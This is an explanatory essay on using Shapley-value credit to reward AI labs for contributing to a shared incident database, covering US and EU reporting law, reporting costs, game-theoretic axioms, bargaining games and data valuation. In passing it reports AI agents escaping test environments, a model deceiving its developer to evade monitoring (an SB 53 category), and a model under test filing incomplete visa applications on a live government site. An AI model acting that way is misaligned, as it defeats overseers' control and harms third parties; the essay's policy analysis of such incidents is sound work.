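# Shapley-Value Credit for AI Labs That Report to a Shared Incident Database

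## Incident pools and what a report costs the lab that files it

An incident pool is a shared database to which several AI developers, or labs, send records of failures, near misses, and other safety data about their systems. Aviation and nuclear power have long had similar databases. As in those fields, the argument for a pool in AI is that a lab can avoid repeating a failure it reads about. But most of the benefit goes to the labs that read the report, while the lab that files it faces embarrassment and sometimes a lawsuit.

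The Shapley value is a formula from game theory that divides what a group achieves among its members according to how much each one adds. A pool could use it to assign each lab credit for the data it sends, in the form of money, access or favourable treatment. Whether that would be fair, and whether it would get labs to report incidents they now keep to themselves, depends a good deal on what the law already requires them to report and what they lose by reporting.

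### What counts as an incident

Regulators have not agreed on what counts as an incident. In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) defined a "control incident" for AI agents, which are systems that act on their own in pursuit of a goal. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean highly advanced AI, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. It does not have to affect anyone outside the lab. If an attacker planted the instruction, for example by hiding it in a web page that the agent reads, the result is not a control incident. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable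 or imminent risk of becoming one.

The European Union instead defines serious incidents by the harm they cause. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an online copy of part of the EU's AI Act, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

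An agent that escapes its test environment but affects nothing before engineers shut it down is a control incident in the US and probably only a near miss in the EU. Two labs with identical histories could therefore report different numbers of incidents because they count by different rules, which matters for any scheme that gives credit for reports.

Some safety data doesn't come from an incident. A lab may hold a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), a description of a hacking group that targets AI companies, or test results showing that a model can help with a dangerous task. Other labs can use all of this, sometimes more easily than an account of a particular accident.

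### Where reports go now

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began work on in 2018. Most of its entries come from press coverage, so a lab's failures can be listed without the lab choosing to report them, and failures that never became public are missing. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that this shared system "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

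Companies can also exchange information confidentially among themselves, or report to a public authority. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, distinguishes between the two in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The brief describes information sharing as continuous, multidirectional and dependent on trust. It describes incident reporting as one-way, from company to authority, and triggered when a specific event crosses a threshold, usually because a law or agreement requires it. The Forum thinks near misses and other low-severity events generally belong in voluntary information sharing.

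*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, likewise treats mandatory reporting thresholds and voluntary reporting channels as separate parts of a system's design.

Credit for contributors would matter most in the confidential exchange among companies, because it receives only what its members choose to send. A press archive does not need the labs' consent, and an authority with legal powers can punish labs that don't report.

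### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The nearest thing to an incident pool among leading labs is an agreement that all of the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The six companies taking part in the first phase are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the exchange is voluntary, only member firms take part, and what they share must fit one of three categories:

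- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them;
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in weapons development, hacking or autonomous action.

The list has no category for incidents. An agent's escape from its test environment would presumably qualify as evidence about autonomy, or because the agent exploited a flaw, but the categories suit what a lab learned from an incident better than a record of what happened.

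The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all concerning safety or security, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. Such a limit is hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns from a rival's report that some training method produces a surprising ability can't easily set that knowledge aside when working on products.

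The Frontier Model Forum reports good results from the first year. Its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, describes members exchanging security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also plans to bring in other frontier developers. Neither the update nor the brief includes a count of what members sent or identifies which members sent it, and any credit scheme would have to start from that record.

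In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum says the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and that uncertainty about what they may lawfully share makes things worse. It predicts that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part in the exchange could itself trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The Forum has an obvious interest in making this argument, since its members are the companies that would face those duties. Still, the prediction is hard to dismiss, because it assumes only that companies respond to incentives.

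The Forum's published accounts of the agreement mention no reward for contributors, such as payment, ranking, or extra access for members who send more. Each member gets what the other members send, and nothing in the published terms makes this depend on the member's own contributions.

### What labs must report by law

California has the most specific American statute, SB 53, enacted in September 2025. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. In the text that appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

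- theft of, unauthorised access to or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
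- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A lab must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the lab must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Cal OES's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for confidential filing.

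These thresholds are high. Three of the four require that someone or something has already been harmed. The statute does not require reports of near misses, and many real failures seem to fall below the thresholds. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website.

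*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". These obligations apply from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

The code of practice sets deadlines for the first report. Labs that sign it have two days after learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signing is optional, but a lab that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. Near misses are only a minor part of this reporting. A signatory reporting a serious incident should include patterns that seem connected to it,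 which may include near-miss data.

A second European duty, on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, applies to few systems so far. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to delay the main high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The October 2026 US federal guidance is voluntary, according to its opening lines and to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Notifying the government is one of its ten recommended practices. The political pressure to report goes further than the guidance. Hoefer writes that earlier that month a White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then appointed an official to design a process for doing so. When NIST published findings from an industry workshop in November, it still listed sharing incident information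 as future work (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

As of December 2026, reporting is still voluntary in all three places for isolated near misses and for most incidents that hurt nobody. Mandatory reports go to authorities, and other labs can't read them. California exempts them from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised totals, the first of which are due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. European law also imposes confidentiality. A lab that wants the details of a rival's failure therefore still depends on the rival to share them.

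### What a report costs

Reputational cost is what a lab loses in customers, investors, legal position or public standing by reporting an incident rather than staying silent. Silence is also risky, because the incident has already happened and may come out anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab would lose 8 units by reporting. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the story comes out and the lab loses 10, since the public tends to punish concealment. The expected loss from silence is 3, so the reputational cost of reporting is 5. This cost is small when journalists are about to uncover the incident, but may be large when only three engineers know about it.

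The loss of customers and investors is the cost people think of first and the hardest to measure. A business choosing between two AI suppliers may prefer the one with no published failures, even if that supplier has only reported fewer of them. Confidential filing reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it, because confidential documents leak and the other members of a pool often compete for the same contracts.

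Legal exposure is better documented. A written account of harm can help anyone suing over that harm, and American plaintiffs can demand internal documents through discovery. McGregor considers this the main reason companies don't catalogue incidents, and points to a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar suits pending. More candid reports increase the exposure. Hoefer notes that a good report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor also has to establish.

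Official assurances and exemptions only partly protect a lab that files a report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law-firm network act legal, relays the European Commission's position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice. California exempts reports from its public-records law, so a newspaper can't obtain them under that law, but the exemption does not by itself stop a court from ordering the lab to produce its own copy.

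Regulatory attention burdens even a lab that has broken no rule, because investigations take up senior staff's time. Under the July 2026 amendment, the European Union's AI Office can inspect premises, copy records and question employees over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If it finds non-compliance, it can reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement on top of any fine. A lab deciding whether to report a near miss has to consider that doing so might lead to an investigation.

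Finally, a report harms the lab that files it by revealing technical progress. Rivals who read that an agent got through three layers of security learn that such an agent exists, and perhaps how its developer trained it. Only pools whose members compete have this problem, and the Forum tries to limit it by promising to protect intellectual property.

These losses differ in where the money goes. Legal fees, damages and staff time spent on an investigation leave the labs altogether, so the labs as a group are poorer. A customer who moves from one lab to another is a loss to the first and a gain to the second, and the group comes out even. The same goes for know-how that a rival picks up, at least in part. (If the customer gives up on AI entirely, the loss is real for the whole group.)

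If 3 of the earlier reputational cost of 5 is legal and regulatory expense and the other 2 is business that goes to a competitor, the reporting lab loses 5, but the two labs together lose only 3. A pool that compensates its members has to decide which of these losses to cover.

### Binding agreements and separate choices

The two branches of game theory describe the same two labs differently. Cooperative game theory assumes that players can make binding agreements. It is used to work out how the members of a group should divide what they achieve together, starting from what each possible group could achieve. Non-cooperative game theory assumes that each player chooses for itself and can't be held to a promise, and it is used to predict what the players will do.

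This example uses the numbers above and assumes that each lab has one incident it could report. Reporting costs the filer 5, of which 2 goes to the other lab as new business. The other lab also gains 6 from the lessons in the report, for a total of 8. The outcomes, compared with neither lab reporting, are as follows.

| | Lab B reports | Lab B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A reports** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 5, B gains 8 |
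| **Lab A stays silent** | A gains 8, B loses 5 | Neither gains |

In the cooperative version, the labs sign an enforceable contract to report. This makes them 6 better off in total, and the only open question is how to split the 6. An equal split seems natural because the two labs are identical. Unequal labs would need a rule for dividing the gain, and the Shapley value is the most famous one.

In the non-cooperative version, if lab B reports, lab A gets 8 by staying silent and 3 by reporting. If B stays silent, A gets nothing by staying silent and loses 5 by reporting. A is therefore better off by 5 if it stays silent, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither lab reports, even though both would prefer that both did.

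Voluntary incident reporting looks much more like the second version. The Forum says its agreement "enables" members to share, and no published term obliges a member to send any particular item. A stricter contract could require members to report everything, but nobody could enforce it without an independent way to find out what a lab had left out, and often only the lab itself knows.

A credit of more than 5 for each report would reverse both labs' choices in this example. But the Shapley value was designed for the cooperative version, where the players have already joined and the worth of every group is known. The question is whether it can also reward labs fairly when each lab decides what to send and harms its reputation by sending it. As of December 2026, no published scheme was known to apply Shapley credit to a pool of AI incident reports. Any answer has to draw on the mathematics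 of the formula, research on data pricing, economic theory about why firms disclose bad news, and the experience of industries that have run reporting systems for much longer.

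## The Shapley value and its four axioms, worked out for three labs

Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 to calculate what a player can expect from taking part in a game. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as an unbiased measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The rule's only input is a figure for what each possible group of players could achieve.

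### Three labs and four flaws

Suppose labs A, B and C send reports to an incident pool, and an outside fund pays 6 units for each distinct flaw the pool documents. Lab A reports flaws 1 and 2, lab B reports flaws 2 and 3, and lab C reports flaw 4. The numbers are invented, and for now reporting costs the labs nothing. Two labs reported flaw 2, but the fund pays for it only once, so the pool's four distinct flaws are worth 24 units.

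The value function v, called the characteristic function in game theory, gives the worth v(S) of the data contributed by each group S of labs. The empty group is worth zero, and the other seven are worth the following.

| Group | Flaws documented | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 12 |
| B | 2, 3 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 3 | 18 |
| A and C | 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| B and C | 2, 3, 4 | 18 |
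| A, B and C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 24 |

A lab's marginal contribution to a group is how much its data raises the group's value, or v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for lab i joining group S. Lab A adds 12 if it joins C, but only 6 if it joins B, because B already has flaw 2. A and B have overlapping data, so each adds less when the other has already contributed. Mathematicians call a value function submodular if a lab's marginal contribution can fall but never rises as the group grows.

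So A's contribution is 12 or 6, depending on which labs are already there. Shapley's solution was to imagine the labs joining one at a time and to average each lab's contribution over every possible order. In the order B, A, C, lab B joins first and adds 12. A then adds only flaw 1, for 6, and C adds flaw 4, for another 6. The other five orders work the same way.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
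|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| **Average** | **9** | **9** | **6** |

The credits are therefore 9, 9 and 6. The calculation uses the orders only for averaging, so the result does not depend on which lab actually filed first.

For n labs, the ordering form of the formula is

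φᵢ(v) = (1 / n!) × Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

where φᵢ(v) is lab i's credit, the sum runs over all n! orders, and P is the set of labs that come before i in the order.

Many orders put the same labs ahead of i, so it saves work to evaluate each group once and weight it by how often it comes up. This gives the weighted-sum form:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all groups S that don't include i, and |S| is the number of labs in S. For lab A, the empty group has weight 1/3, B alone 1/6, C alone 1/6, and B and C together 1/3. A's credit is 12/3 + 6/6 + 12/6 + 6/3, which is 9 again.

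### Splitting each flaw separately

A quicker method gives the same numbers. The 6 units for flaw 2 go to whichever of A and B joins first. Each joins before the other in half the orders, so each gets 3. Lab A also gets all 6 units for flaw 1, for a total of 9.

Luo, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *On Shapley Value in Data Assemblage Under Independent Utility*, prove that Shapley credit can be worked out record by record whenever the value of a dataset is the sum of the values of its records. If m contributors each hold a record in full, each gets 1/m of that record's value.

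The shortcut fails when a record takes more than one contributor to complete, as in this example adapted from Luo and colleagues. Suppose that A has a log of the first half of an attack, B and C hold identical logs of the second half, and the fund pays its 6 units only for the whole attack. A completes the record whenever B or C has joined before it, which happens in four of the six orders. B completes it only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The Shapley credits are therefore 4 for A and 1 each for B and C, whereas an equal split would give each lab 2. Lab A's log and lab B's are complementary data because each adds more value once the other is in the pool.

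Without a shortcut, calculating Shapley values for n labs requires evaluating 2ⁿ groups, so each new lab doubles the number. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and Luo and colleagues show that this remains true even when record values simply add up. Data markets with thousands of contributors usually average over a random sample of the orders in which contributors could join instead. The error may be a tiny share of the total and still exceed what a small contributor is owed.

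This matters little when there are only a few labs. The six companies in the first phase of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement form 64 groups, counting the empty one, and a spreadsheet could easily hold a value for each. Working out what those values should be is much harder.

### The four axioms

A credit rule takes any value function and returns a credit for each lab. Shapley asked what a reasonable rule should satisfy. In the form now usual, there are four conditions:

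- **Efficiency:** the credits of all the labs add up to exactly v(N), where N is the group of all labs.
- **Symmetry:** if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every group S that contains neither i nor j, then labs i and j get equal credit.
- **Null player:** if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every group S, then lab i gets no credit.
- **Additivity:** for any two value functions v and w on the same labs, each lab's credit under v + w is its credit under v plus its credit under w.

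Efficiency here means that the pool hands out all 24 units and no more. Symmetry means that A and B receive equal shares, since each is worth 12 alone and each adds 12 to C. Additivity means that if a second fund starts paying for the same reports, each lab receives the same total whether the pool divides the two payments separately or together.

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists Shapley's original axioms, of which there were three, because a single condition covered both efficiency and null players.

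Shapley proved in 1953 that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms. The four rules below also seem sensible, but each breaks exactly one axiom when a pool's value is simply the number of flaws in it.

| Rule | A | B | C | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the total equally | 8 | 8 | 8 | Null player |
| Pay what each lab added in the order A, B, C | 12 | 6 | 6 | Symmetry |
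| Pay what the pool would lose without the lab | 6 | 6 | 6 | Efficiency |
| Pay in proportion to what each lab's data is worth alone | 9.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 | Additivity |

Equal division breaks the null player axiom because a fourth lab with nothing to report would get a share. Crediting each lab with what the pool would lose without it is a common way to value data, but here it leaves 6 units unassigned, and no lab gets credit for flaw 2. Luo and colleagues mention the same defect when two contributors hold identical data, because the rule then values both at zero.

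Under the proportional rule, which looks the most reasonable of the four, lab C gets 4.8 if the fund settles all the flaws at once and 6 if it settles them one at a time, because only C reported flaw 4. The labs would then have a reason to argue about which way the fund should settle.

### Why only one rule fits

The proof builds complicated games from simple ones called unanimity games. In a unanimity game, any group that includes every member of a particular group T is worth a fixed amount c, and every other group is worth zero.

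The axioms allow only one way to divide c. Labs outside T add nothing, so they get no credit. Labs inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal credit. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to c, so each lab in T gets c divided by the number of labs in T.

Every value function is a sum of unanimity games. We find them by starting with the single labs and working up to larger groups, adding whatever correction each group needs. In the example, A, B and C are worth 12, 12 and 6 on their own. A and B together are worth 18, which is 6 less than the sum of their separate values, so the pair needs a correction of −6. The remaining groups need no correction. For instance, A and C are worth exactly 12 + 6, and all three labs are worth 12 + 12 + 6 − 6.

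By additivity, A's credit is 12 from its own game minus 3 for its half of the correction, or 9. B's credit is also 9, and C's is 6. The correction is −6 because the fund pays for flaw 2 only once, and the two labs that reported it share the correction equally. Any rule that satisfies the four axioms must give these credits, and the same argument works for any value function. The proof also requires checking that the Shapley formula satisfies the axioms. Efficiency, for instance, holds because the contributions in each order add up to v(N).

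The proof relies mostly on additivity, the axiom with the least obvious connection to fairness. Additivity constrains how the rule treats games that nobody is playing, which a lab might reasonably consider irrelevant. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) narrows this problem by showing that, to fix the credits in a given game, it is enough to apply the axioms to the smaller games that remain when some players are absent, and to sums and differences of those.

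*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), a working paper whose result appeared in a journal in 1985, replaces the additivity and null player axioms with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that a player's share not fall if the player's marginal contribution to every group rises or stays the same from one game to another. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property.

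Suppose C documents two more flaws that no other lab has found. Lab A's marginal contributions don't change, so strong monotonicity requires its credit to stay at 9, and all 12 extra units go to C. Under the proportional rule, A's credit would rise from 9.6 to about 10.3 because of work that C did. For an incident pool, Young's version is probably easier to defend to a sceptical lab, because it makes the lab's credit depend only on what its own data adds.

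### Where an axiom can fail to fit

The axioms don't guarantee that a lab will join, that its reports are true, or that its credit will cover its costs. If filing its report costs lab C 7 units of business, a credit of 6 leaves it worse off than if it had filed nothing, and all four axioms still hold. If C invents a fifth flaw and the fund believes it, C's credit rises by 6.

These gaps arise because cooperative game theory starts from a group that has already formed. It recommends payoffs but is "silent about how to impose them" (Serrano, 2004, *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*).

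The Shapley value provably satisfies its four axioms for every value function. But an axiom can still be a poor fit for an incident pool in three ways.

The value function may describe the wrong situation. In the example, v counts flaws, so a trivial flaw and a dangerous one are each worth 6. If the pool exists to prevent accidents, the formula will divide the wrong total. Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games* that the standard value function also assumes that players outside a group can't stop it from achieving its worth. It leaves out harm that one lab's report does to another.

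The efficiency axiom requires the whole reward to be divided among the labs, which makes sense for 24 units of cash because whatever one lab receives is no longer available to the others. It makes less sense if the reward is permission to read the database, since one lab's reading doesn't reduce what the others can read.

A division of credit can also satisfy an axiom exactly and still be unfair or unstable. Symmetry gives A and B equal credit even if A lost a major customer by reporting and B lost nothing. Economists often test stability with the core, the set of divisions that no player or group of players could improve on by leaving. The Shapley value isn't always in the core. In the example, A and B each get 9 but are worth 12 alone. No division of the 24 units is in the core, because the labs' separate worths add up to 30.

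A may still have reason to stay in the pool, because 12 is what its data would be worth if no other lab reported. If A left and sold its reports while B continued to report flaw 2, the fund would still pay for that flaw only once, and A might collect only 6. The pool looks unstable because v(A) is treated as what A could get by leaving, which is a problem with the value function.

The remedy depends on which kind of misfit is present. A pool can re-estimate a bad value function, or replace an indivisible reward with a divisible one. If the credits are unfair even with the right value function and a divisible reward, the pool needs an extra payment or another rule.

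### Bargaining games that lead to the Shapley value

Labs might also reach the Shapley division by bargaining, without a pool operator to calculate it. Since the 1980s, economists have designed several non-cooperative games in which self-interested players arrive at this division. This work is part of the Nash program, named after the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1953 using cooperative and non-cooperative game theory to check each other.

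In the earliest of the three best-known games, from Gul (1989), *Bargaining Foundations of Shapely Value*, players buy each other out. Each player holds a resource that is worth more in combination with others. McQuillin and Sugden (2016) describe the rules in *Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value*. In every period, two players are chosen at random, and one of them, also chosen at random, offers to buy the other's resources. A player who accepts takes the money and leaves, and the buyer holds both sets of resources. The remaining players also earn some income each period from what they hold. Gul proves that as the time between periods shrinks to zero, the payoffs in efficient equilibria approach the Shapley value.

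The result holds only if groups are worth more together than apart, so it doesn't cover labs A and B, which are worth 24 separately and 18 together. The game may also have other equilibria with different payoffs. McQuillin and Sugden remove those by adding a deadline, but this requires a stricter condition on the value function.

The bidding game in Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein's *Bidding for the surplus* (2001) is easier to follow with numbers. *An implementation of the Owen value*, by Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga, describes its stages, which for labs would go as follows.

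1. Each lab names a bid to every other lab, which it will pay if it wins. A bid can be negative, in which case the winner receives money. The winner is the lab whose bids to others most exceed the bids it receives, with ties settled at random. It pays its bids and becomes the proposer.
2. The proposer offers each of the other labs a price for its data.
3. The others accept or reject in turn. If all accept, the proposer pays them and collects the value of the whole pool. If any lab rejects, the proposer leaves with only what its own data is worth alone, and the rest start again at stage 1.

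In the attack where A recorded the first half and B and C each recorded the second, the game is easiest to solve backwards. If A proposes and someone rejects its offer, B and C are left with two copies of the same half, which are worth nothing, so they will accept zero. If B proposes and someone rejects its offer, A and C can still complete the record and will split the 6 units equally, so B has to offer them 3 each and keeps nothing.

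Proposing is therefore worth 6 to A and nothing to B or C, and the bids offset the difference. In equilibrium A bids 1 to each of the others, while B and C each bid 1 to A and −2 to each other. Each lab's bids to the others then add up to the same total as the bids it receives, so the labs tie and the winner is drawn at random. If A wins, it pays out 2 and collects 6, for a total of 4. If B wins, it pays A 1, receives 2 from C, pays each of them 3 for their data and collects 6, which leaves it with 1. Whoever wins, A ends up with its Shapley credit of 4, and B and C with theirs of 1 each. A lab that raised its bids to be sure of winning would only pay more.

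Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein prove that every equilibrium of this kind gives the Shapley value, provided that each lab adds at least as much to any group as its data is worth alone. The example with four flaws fails this condition, since A's data is worth 12 units alone but adds only 6 to B's. If A were the proposer, it would have to offer 12 to B and 6 to C, keeping only 6 of the 24 units, so it would rather have its offer rejected and leave with 12. A modified version of the game covers such cases by letting players split into whatever groups are worth most in total. In this example, each lab would stand alone and the three would expect a combined 30 units, which the fund would never pay.

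Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Bargaining and Value*, describe a game that does work for the four flaws. A randomly chosen player proposes a division to everyone. If anyone rejects it, the same players usually play another round, but the proposer may instead drop out with nothing. The only condition is that adding a player never lowers a group's worth, as Calvo and Gutiérrez-López (2014) state in *A strategic approach for the discounted Shapley values*.

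If the risk of dropping out is 10%, A offers B 9.3 and C 6 when it proposes, and keeps 8.7. When B proposes, it offers A 9.3 and C 6, and also keeps 8.7. When C proposes, it offers A and B 9 each and keeps 6. Averaged over the three possible proposers, the payoffs are 9 for A, 9 for B and 6 for C. As the risk approaches zero, each proposal approaches this same split.

Small changes to the rules can produce a quite different division. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López report that if a player other than the proposer drops out after a rejection, the average becomes an equal split, or 8 units each in the example. The result also moves towards equality if delay leaves the players worse off. For reasons like this, Serrano is reluctant to call such games "foundations" of a cooperative solution and thinks the word suits the axioms better.

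All three games assume that deals are enforceable. A lab that accepts a price has to hand over its data, and the buyer has to pay. Serrano recalls Nash admitting that his bargaining model needed "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments".

The games also assume that every player knows the value function before bargaining starts, because a lab must know what each group's data is worth to bid or judge an offer. This assumption nearly contradicts the premise that incidents are undisclosed. To know that B's reports are worth 12 alone but add only 6 to A's own, A would already have to know that B had found flaw 2.

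## What the value function should measure: null players and additivity

The Shapley axioms apply only after someone has chosen a value function, and in an incident pool that choice largely determines how much credit each lab gets. The value function could count reports, count the distinct flaws they document, estimate how much they narrow the uncertainty about how often AI systems fail, or estimate how much harm they avert. Each option gives a valid set of Shapley credits, but the four sets can differ greatly for the same reports.

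### Four scores for the same filings

In the earlier example, lab A reported flaws 1 and 2, B reported flaws 2 and 3, and C reported flaw 4. Suppose flaw 3 caused five incidents at B and B reported each one, so B filed six reports, A filed two, and C filed one. Each of these labs ran its agents for one unit of exposure, perhaps a million hours. A fourth lab, D, ran its agents for nine units and had no incidents. Other labs avoid 14 units of harm by learning about flaw 4, and 2 units for each of the other flaws they learn about.

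With these invented numbers, the labs' shares of the total Shapley credit are as follows, rounded to the nearest per cent.

| What v measures | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 22% | 67% | 11% | 0% |
| Distinct flaws | 38% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Reduction in uncertainty | 18% | 18% | 18% | 47% |
| Harm averted | 15% | 15% | 70% | 0% |

B, C and D each get far more credit than the other labs under one of the measures. Every row satisfies all four axioms, so the pool can't use the axioms to choose a measure.

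Counting reports is easy but has few other advantages. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) points out that data can be copied at almost no cost. A lab credited for each report could therefore file the same incident three times. Counting distinct flaws removes the reward for copies, but someone then has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw, and a trivial flaw still earns as much credit as a dangerous one.

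To measure uncertainty, the pool needs data on each lab's exposure as well as its incidents, a statistical model, and some reason to think that the labs' systems are similar enough for one lab's record to inform another's.

Harm averted is the measure closest to the pool's purpose, but nobody can observe it, because when a warning works there is no accident to count. The pool would have to estimate how many other labs would have had the same failure, how bad it would have been, and whether they acted on the warning. In practice a panel would probably assign severity scores, and the credit would depend mostly on the panel's judgment.

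Two value functions can divide credit very differently even when both measure information. Chen (2020), in *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning*, simulated seven data holders and calculated their Shapley values using Fisher information, which counts each new record at full value, and mutual information, which counts new records for less as data accumulates. Both ranked the holders in the same order. But the largest contributor's share of the credit was 43% under Fisher information and 21% under mutual information, while the second-smallest contributor's share was 2% under Fisher information and 13% under mutual information. The difference would matter to a pool that pays its contributors, but not much to one that only publishes a ranking.

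### Data Shapley and the stability of its scores

Data Shapley, the best-known application of the formula to data, uses a model's performance as the value function. Given a training set, a learning algorithm and a performance score, *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) defines the worth of a group of contributors as the score of a model trained only on their data.

For an incident pool, the model could be a detector that flags dangerous behaviour in agents' logs, tested on incidents it has not seen. The pool would randomly sample orders in which the labs could join. For each order, it would add one lab's data at a time, retrain the detector, and record how much the score changed. Once the score came close to the full dataset's score, the pool could stop and count the remaining labs' contributions in that order as zero.

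Ghorbani and Zou tried this with patient data from 22 British health centres. For predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre received a clearly negative value. In the full dataset, age was the strongest predictor of the disease, but in Nottingham the patients who developed it were not significantly older than those who didn't. Ghorbani and Zou suspect this difference explains the negative value. Nothing suggests that Nottingham's records were false. An incident pool that used this method would have to decide whether a lab with honest but unusual data should get nothing, or even owe the pool money.

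The method also needs a test set that represents the cases a model will be used on in future. Chen notes that such a set is hard to collect, and this seems especially true for AI incidents, because the next serious failure may not resemble any earlier one.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists Data Shapley as a way to support traceable decisions about compensation, among other things, though the OECD does not vet or endorse the entries. Recent experiments suggest that Data Shapley scores are often too unstable for compensation decisions.

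In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) ranked the records in eight public datasets by their Shapley values, once using a model's accuracy as the score and once using its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Both are defensible ways to judge a model. The correlation between the two rankings (1 means identical, −1 means reversed) ranged from 0.95 on one dataset to −0.47 on another, where records that ranked high under one score tended to rank low under the other.

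Payouts also depend on how the value function treats groups too small to train a model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, varied only the size below which a group counts as worthless. On a dataset of credit records, changing this threshold could move the median record's payout by about five times the average payout, and some records' payouts by up to 15 times the average.

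The same thing happens with labs A, B and C. When the pool awarded its 24 units for four flaws, the credits were 9, 9 and 6. If the pool decides that data from one lab alone is too little to evaluate, and sets the worth of each lab on its own to zero, the credits become 8, 8 and 8, even though the reports are the same.

Data preparation affects the scores too. In one test, Naggita and LaChance (2025), *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, handled missing entries in two different ways, and the resulting rankings of the same records had a correlation of only 0.32. They also valued data from climate simulations, 91% of which had run successfully. Two Shapley-based methods gave lower values to the simulations that crashed, which is worrying for an incident pool, where rare failures matter most. A variant that treats each class separately largely removed the difference, but Naggita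 and LaChance still argue against using such scores to set prices.

Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, kept the training data fixed and added small amounts of random noise to the test data. The Shapley values shrank towards zero, and fewer of them were positive. A pool might add such noise to its test incidents to protect confidentiality, which would change the credits.

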